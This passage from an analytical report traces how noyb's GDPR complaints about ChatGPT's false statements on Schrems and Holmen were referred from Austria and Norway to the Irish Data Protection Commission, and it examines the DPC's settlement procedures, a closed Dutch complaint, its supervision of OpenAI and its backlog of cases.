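| 13 June 2024 | 45 | The DSB asks noyb to clarify its request not to apply the one-stop-shop |
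| 22 June 2024 | 54 | OpenAI sends Schrems a reply to his access request |
| 22 July 2024 | 84 | The DSB issues a settlement notice and withholds a letter from OpenAI |
| 2 August 2024 | 95 | The DSB confirms that the letter is not confidential |
| 5 August 2024 | 98 | noyb submits objections |
| 6 September 2024 | 130 | The DSB finds that the case is not Austria's alone |
| 20 January 2025 | 266 | The DPC passes the complaint to a complaint-handling unit |

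The DSB seems to have decided early that OpenAI had its main establishment in Ireland. It told noyb so on 23 May. The taskforce's report, dated the same day, took the same view of the one-stop-shop. The DSB did not ask noyb to clarify its objection to the one-stop-shop until three weeks later. noyb seems to have expected this, since it wrote on the day it filed that the case would probably go through EU cooperation.

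The conciliation produced something for Schrems, but noyb thought OpenAI's reply of 22 June was still incomplete. A month later, the DSB notified noyb that it had two weeks to challenge the settlement. The DSB was probably using a provision of Austria's Data Protection Act that lets a company fix an alleged breach while a case is pending. If the complainant does not explain in time why they think the breach remains, the DSB can close the case without a decision. noyb replied on the last day, objecting to both the procedure and the substance.

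In the meantime, the DSB barred noyb from inspecting a letter from OpenAI, although it had already sent noyb the full text. It took eleven days to confirm that the letter was not confidential.

The finding of 6 September is narrower than the warning in May. According to noyb's summary, the DSB concluded only that Austria did not have sole jurisdiction, which would be true even if the DSB kept an important role as a concerned authority. The log does not include the transfer date. The complaint reached the DPC's complaint-handling unit 136 days after the finding, which is longer than the DSB had taken to make the finding.

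### The referral from Norway

The Norwegian complaint moved faster. Datatilsynet confirmed receipt on the day noyb filed and sent updates on 22 April and 9 May 2025. On 30 June, 102 days after filing, noyb heard from the DPC, which it describes in its log as "now lead supervisory authority". The transfer may have happened some weeks earlier. Attempted conciliation accounted for much of the delay in Austria, but there is no such attempt in noyb's log of the Norwegian case, and no decision on the temporary restriction that Holmen had asked for.

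Neither Datatilsynet nor the DSB appears to have published its reasons for rejecting noyb's argument. The DSB's remark about OpenAI's main establishment comes closest to a reason, and it is public only through noyb's log. The DPC has not published an assessment of who makes the decisions at OpenAI either. OpenAI's press statement about the Norwegian complaint addressed the accuracy of its models but not jurisdiction.

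Under the Board's opinion, the authorities should share their conclusions about a company's main establishment with one another, and they can take a disagreement to the Board. They may have discussed OpenAI this way without telling the public. If the DSB or Datatilsynet had accepted noyb's argument, that would have called into question Ireland's role in every other cross-border case about ChatGPT, including the earlier Dutch complaint.

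## What the Irish regulator can do with the complaints, and what it has done

Most complaints that other countries' authorities send to Dublin end without a ruling. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of these, 163 ended in an amicable resolution and only six in a formal decision. noyb wants a ruling, so it matters how a complaint gets past the settlement stage and who then decides it.

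### The route of a referred complaint

Section 109 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 requires the DPC to first assess whether the two sides are likely to settle within a reasonable time. If it thinks they are, it can take whatever steps it considers appropriate to help them. If they settle, Irish law treats the complaint as withdrawn, and the DPC makes no finding on whether the company broke the GDPR.

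If there is no settlement, the DPC examines the complaint and may open a statutory inquiry under section 110. It can also open one without a complaint. The company can comment on the proposed findings before the DPC decides.

In a cross-border case, the other authorities concerned have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection" to the DPC's draft decision (Article 60 GDPR). If the DPC revises its draft to meet the objection, the others have two more weeks to respond. If it won't revise the draft, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB, which normally has a month to settle it by a two-thirds majority (Article 65). The DPC then issues a final decision that follows the EDPB's ruling.

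Authorities often settle their differences before that point. In a 2025 case about a suspended Microsoft account, one authority objected to the DPC's draft, the two worked out a new version, and all the others accepted it.

An objection can also widen a case. In December 2022, following complaints from noyb, the EDPB ordered the DPC to carry out new investigations into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The DPC argued in the EU's General Court that the EDPB had no power to do this, and lost in January 2025. So if the DPC looked only at Schrems's access request and ignored the false date of birth, the DSB could object that the investigation was too narrow, and the EDPB could order the DPC to extend it.

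The outcome determines who issues the final decision, and therefore where the losing side can challenge it.

| Outcome | Who issues the decision | Where to challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Amicable resolution | Nobody; the DPC closes the file | Irish High Court, which reviews the DPC's procedure |
| Complaint rejected or dismissed | The authority that received it (the DSB or Datatilsynet) | Austria or Norway |
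| Complaint upheld | The DPC | Ireland |
| Complaint upheld in part | Each authority issues its own part | Both countries |

If his complaint were rejected entirely, Schrems could challenge the decision at home. If he won but thought the remedy too weak, he would have to go to court in Ireland. If the DPC upheld his complaint about access but rejected the one about accuracy, he might need lawyers in both countries.

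### A Dutch user's complaint

The DPC has already closed one complaint about ChatGPT, and it is the best available guide to how noyb's might go. On 17 June 2023 a user asked OpenAI for a list of the categories of personal data it had processed about them, and a copy of all their data that it had used to train any model. The user also wanted to know:

- OpenAI's legal basis for the training;
- which third parties had supplied or received the data;
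- whether OpenAI thought that Article 22 GDPR, on automated decisions, applied to any of its processing.

The user found OpenAI's answer unsatisfactory and complained to the Dutch authority on 4 October 2023, which sent the case to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) in April 2024. The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes what happened next.

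The DPC thought the case suitable for a settlement because it involved a consumer who had tried and failed to exercise a right against a service provider. It wrote to OpenAI on 25 September 2024, nearly six months after receiving the file. OpenAI replied three weeks later. It told the user which categories of data it had processed and who it had shared them with, explained its retention policy and how it trained its models, and sent a copy of the personal data it held.

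The user replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied. They said OpenAI's system did not make their data easy to access, and they objected to the use of their data for training, including information about them that search engines could find.

In its second reply, on 4 November, OpenAI said that its training data are unstructured and not linked to particular identities, and that it has no index like a search engine's for finding information about one person. It said it can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that this would miss other information about the same person. It had searched for the user's verified email address and found nothing. It promised to filter the user's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

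The DPC concluded that the dispute appeared to be over and asked the user to say by a certain date if they disagreed. It heard nothing more. On 9 May 2025, nineteen months after the user had complained, it recorded that the parties had resolved the complaint "in its entirety".

That description is generous, since the user's last recorded message was a complaint about OpenAI's answer, and OpenAI never supplied a full copy of the training data about them. There is also no recorded answer on Article 22 or the legal basis for training, though OpenAI may have covered these in its letters. Still, the user got more from OpenAI through the DPC than they had got alone, and they had a chance to object. Their silence could mean that the promise about future training satisfied them, or that they had given up.

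The access request and the complaint both came before OpenAI's Irish company took over ChatGPT in Europe, yet the DPC accepted the case and named the Irish company as the respondent. This shows that the DPC will at least handle a complaint from that period. It doesn't show that the DPC believes it can rule on everything OpenAI did in 2023, because an access request without a proper answer is a continuing breach.

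### What noyb could settle

Schrems's access request is the part of noyb's complaints closest to the Dutch case. The DPC could probably get him a fuller answer about the sources and recipients of his data, but probably not everything OpenAI's training data contain about him, since OpenAI would presumably say again that it can't find it all. And noyb, which contested the DSB's attempted settlement in 2024, is unlikely to let a deadline pass without responding.

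The parties could in principle settle the accuracy claims too, if the complainants accepted what OpenAI offered. Holmen might reasonably accept a reliable promise that ChatGPT will never repeat the story about his children. The choice is legally his, although noyb wants a precedent and would gain much less from a private promise. Schrems, whose complaint is about his birthday, has less reason to compromise because he runs noyb.

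OpenAI's explanation to the Dutch user also suggests a problem with Holmen's demand for deletion. If the model made up the murders, the training data may contain no document about them, so OpenAI could find nothing to delete. Holmen could still complain about what the model produces, which is why noyb also asks for fine-tuning.

A settlement can't include a fine or a finding of infringement. To impose or find either, the DPC would have to take the case through to a decision, or settle it and then open its own inquiry. Its recent decisions on individual complaints give noyb little reason to expect a fine. Of its six decisions in cross-border cases in 2025, four issued reprimands, one of which came with an order to change company policies, and two cleared the company. None imposed a fine or ruled on the accuracy principle.

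The general position of the Data Protection Commission (DPC) on correcting data is more encouraging for noyb. The DPC said in the annual report that the right to correction applies in particular to facts that can be objectively proved true or false. A date of birth and a murder conviction both qualify. But the DPC added that an organisation that cannot correct data directly may sometimes meet its obligations with a supplementary statement.

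OpenAI could try to use this. A note giving Schrems's real date of birth whenever ChatGPT discussed him would do more for him than the general warnings that the EDPB's taskforce considered insufficient. However, the DPC's examples involve fixed documents, such as medical records, to which a note can be attached, whereas ChatGPT writes a new answer each time. If OpenAI could reliably add the right date to every answer about him, it could probably make ChatGPT give the right date in the first place.

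### Where the two complaints stand

Neither complaint has a recorded outcome. *Artificial Intelligence*, noyb's overview of its AI cases, lists the Austrian one as still pending on 26 October 2026, almost two and a half years after noyb filed it. The last step in noyb's detailed log, as of December 2025, is from 20 January 2025, when the DPC transferred the complaint to a complaint-handling unit.

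The Norwegian complaint was pending on 24 November 2026, twenty months after filing. noyb had logged no further developments in the case since the DPC's update of 30 June 2025.

The DPC may have been corresponding with OpenAI in the meantime without this appearing in noyb's logs. In the Dutch case, it had the complaint for almost six months before it wrote to the company. But that whole case took thirteen months, and the DPC has now had the Austrian complaint for well over a year and a half. That could be because noyb will not settle or because the DPC has made little progress, but the public record doesn't show which.

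### Supervision for OpenAI, an inquiry for X

The DPC does not appear to have opened a formal inquiry into OpenAI. Its 2025 annual report mentions none, but this isn't conclusive because the report describes only inquiries that had finished or reached an important stage. The DPC had 87 statutory inquiries open at the end of that year, 53 of them cross-border.

OpenAI does appear in the chapter on supervision, the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) term for monitoring and advising companies outside complaints and inquiries. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as a voluntary model that allows the regulator to influence a product's design before the company starts processing people's data.

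In February 2025, for example, OpenAI told the DPC that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a restaurant table, in the EU. The DPC reviewed OpenAI's risk assessment and asked for a demonstration of how the system worked internally. It then recommended that OpenAI give users clearer information. OpenAI rewrote its help page and the notices users see when they start, and launched the product in July.

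The DPC has dealt with X, the social media company, more severely. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended that September. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry on its own initiative into the use of public posts to develop the Grok models, including whether that use was lawful. The DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025.

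Part of the difference may be that OpenAI brought ChatGPT Agent to the DPC five months before launch, while X was already using the posts when the DPC went to court. But that would explain only why the DPC has not investigated ChatGPT Agent. The false statements noyb complained about came from a product already on the market, and pre-launch advice about a different feature does not correct them.

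Supervision can still achieve a lot. In his essay for the Cross-Border Data Forum, Christakis credits the DPC with persuading Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024. The pause lasted nearly a year, and Meta resumed with better notices, an easier way to object and more technical safeguards. noyb had filed eleven complaints about Meta's plans, and its overview now lists six as lost and five as pending. Users got most of these changes without any authority ruling in noyb's favour.

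More recently, several companies dropped plans to train AI on private messages after the DPC intervened, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026). The DPC did not name the companies or announce an inquiry, but it said that such training breaks the GDPR. So it is willing to take a clear legal position without a formal decision, though it has not done so on false statements by chatbots.

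Christakis cautions that this approach improves particular practices without setting a legal precedent. That seems especially relevant to accuracy, because OpenAI and noyb disagree about what the law requires when a model gets a fact about someone wrong, and a regulator's advice doesn't settle that, though it can lead OpenAI to write a better notice.

### Is Ireland too slow?

noyb called the Irish regulator inactive in its Norwegian complaint, and some of the DPC's own figures support the charge. From 2018 to the end of 2025 it received 1,927 cross-border complaints as lead authority and concluded 1,519, leaving about 400 open. In 2025 it received 315 and concluded 208, so the backlog grew by more than a hundred.

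Individual cases can take years. One person asked Meta for their data in 2018, and the DPC issued a preliminary draft decision on Meta's refusal only in October 2025. Two months later, Meta went to court to challenge that draft.

The DPC has also collected little of the €4.04 billion in fines it has issued since May 2018. In 2025 it collected €125,000, all from a Dublin education board.

The DPC can fairly blame the courts for much of that last figure. A court must confirm every fine before the DPC can collect it, and large companies usually have the money and the motive to appeal. TikTok is appealing a €530 million fine from April 2025, and in November it persuaded the High Court to suspend the DPC's orders about TikTok's data transfers to China until the appeal ends.

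The DPC's main defence of its record on complaints is its workload. New cases rose by 45% in 2025 to 16,160, and the DPC has acknowledged that this lengthened its response times. The commissioners told reporters in June 2026 that many people now use AI to write complaints, which makes the complaints longer and harder to follow. Only about a quarter of the DPC's 295 staff deal directly with complaints, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). The DPC can also point out that it concluded 43% more cross-border complaints in 2025 than in 2024.

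The 45% figure includes requests for advice, so it somewhat overstates the problem. Only 3,385 of the new cases went on to complaint handling, a rise of 27%, but that is still a heavy load for a staff of this size.

Other countries are slow too. In late October 2026, 408 of noyb's 890 cases were pending across all authorities. One of its complaints, about cookies on a website, went from Vienna to the Dutch authority and led to a decision by the Belgian Data Protection Authority (2025) about four years after noyb filed it. The national investigations of ChatGPT from 2023 have not produced a lasting decision.

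Workload is a good reason to delay ordinary complaints, but a weaker one for delaying these two. Both raise the same question about the accuracy principle, and the answer would affect anyone whose name a chatbot might be asked about. The DPC says it prioritises work that benefits the most people. By that standard, it should have given these complaints higher priority.

### Remedies for delay

Article 78(2) GDPR gives complainants a right to go to court if the competent authority does not handle their complaint, or does not tell them about its progress or outcome within three months. If noyb's log is complete, the DPC has gone far longer than three months without giving an update in the Norwegian case.

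The DPC must be sued in Ireland, because Article 78(3) sends cases against an authority to the courts of its own country. An Irish judge could order the DPC to proceed with the complaint but would be unlikely to tell it what to conclude. Litigation in Ireland is also a financial risk for a small non-profit. noyb had sued the DPC there for allegedly failing to investigate parts of noyb's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp complaints. In January 2025 it withdrew the case and agreed to pay part of the DPC's costs.

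noyb might have an alternative at home. Article 77(2) makes the authority that received a complaint responsible for keeping the complainant informed, so Schrems could argue in an Austrian court that the DSB has failed to do so. At best, this would probably get him a progress report.

EU legislators agreed a new regulation on GDPR procedure in November 2025 to address the delays. It gives authorities 12 months to investigate a cross-border case under a simplified procedure and 15 months for a normal one, with up to 12 months more for the most complex cases. It applies from 2 April 2027, and the deadlines appear to cover only complaints made after that date. If so, the DPC will still have no fixed deadline for deciding Schrems's or Holmen's complaint.
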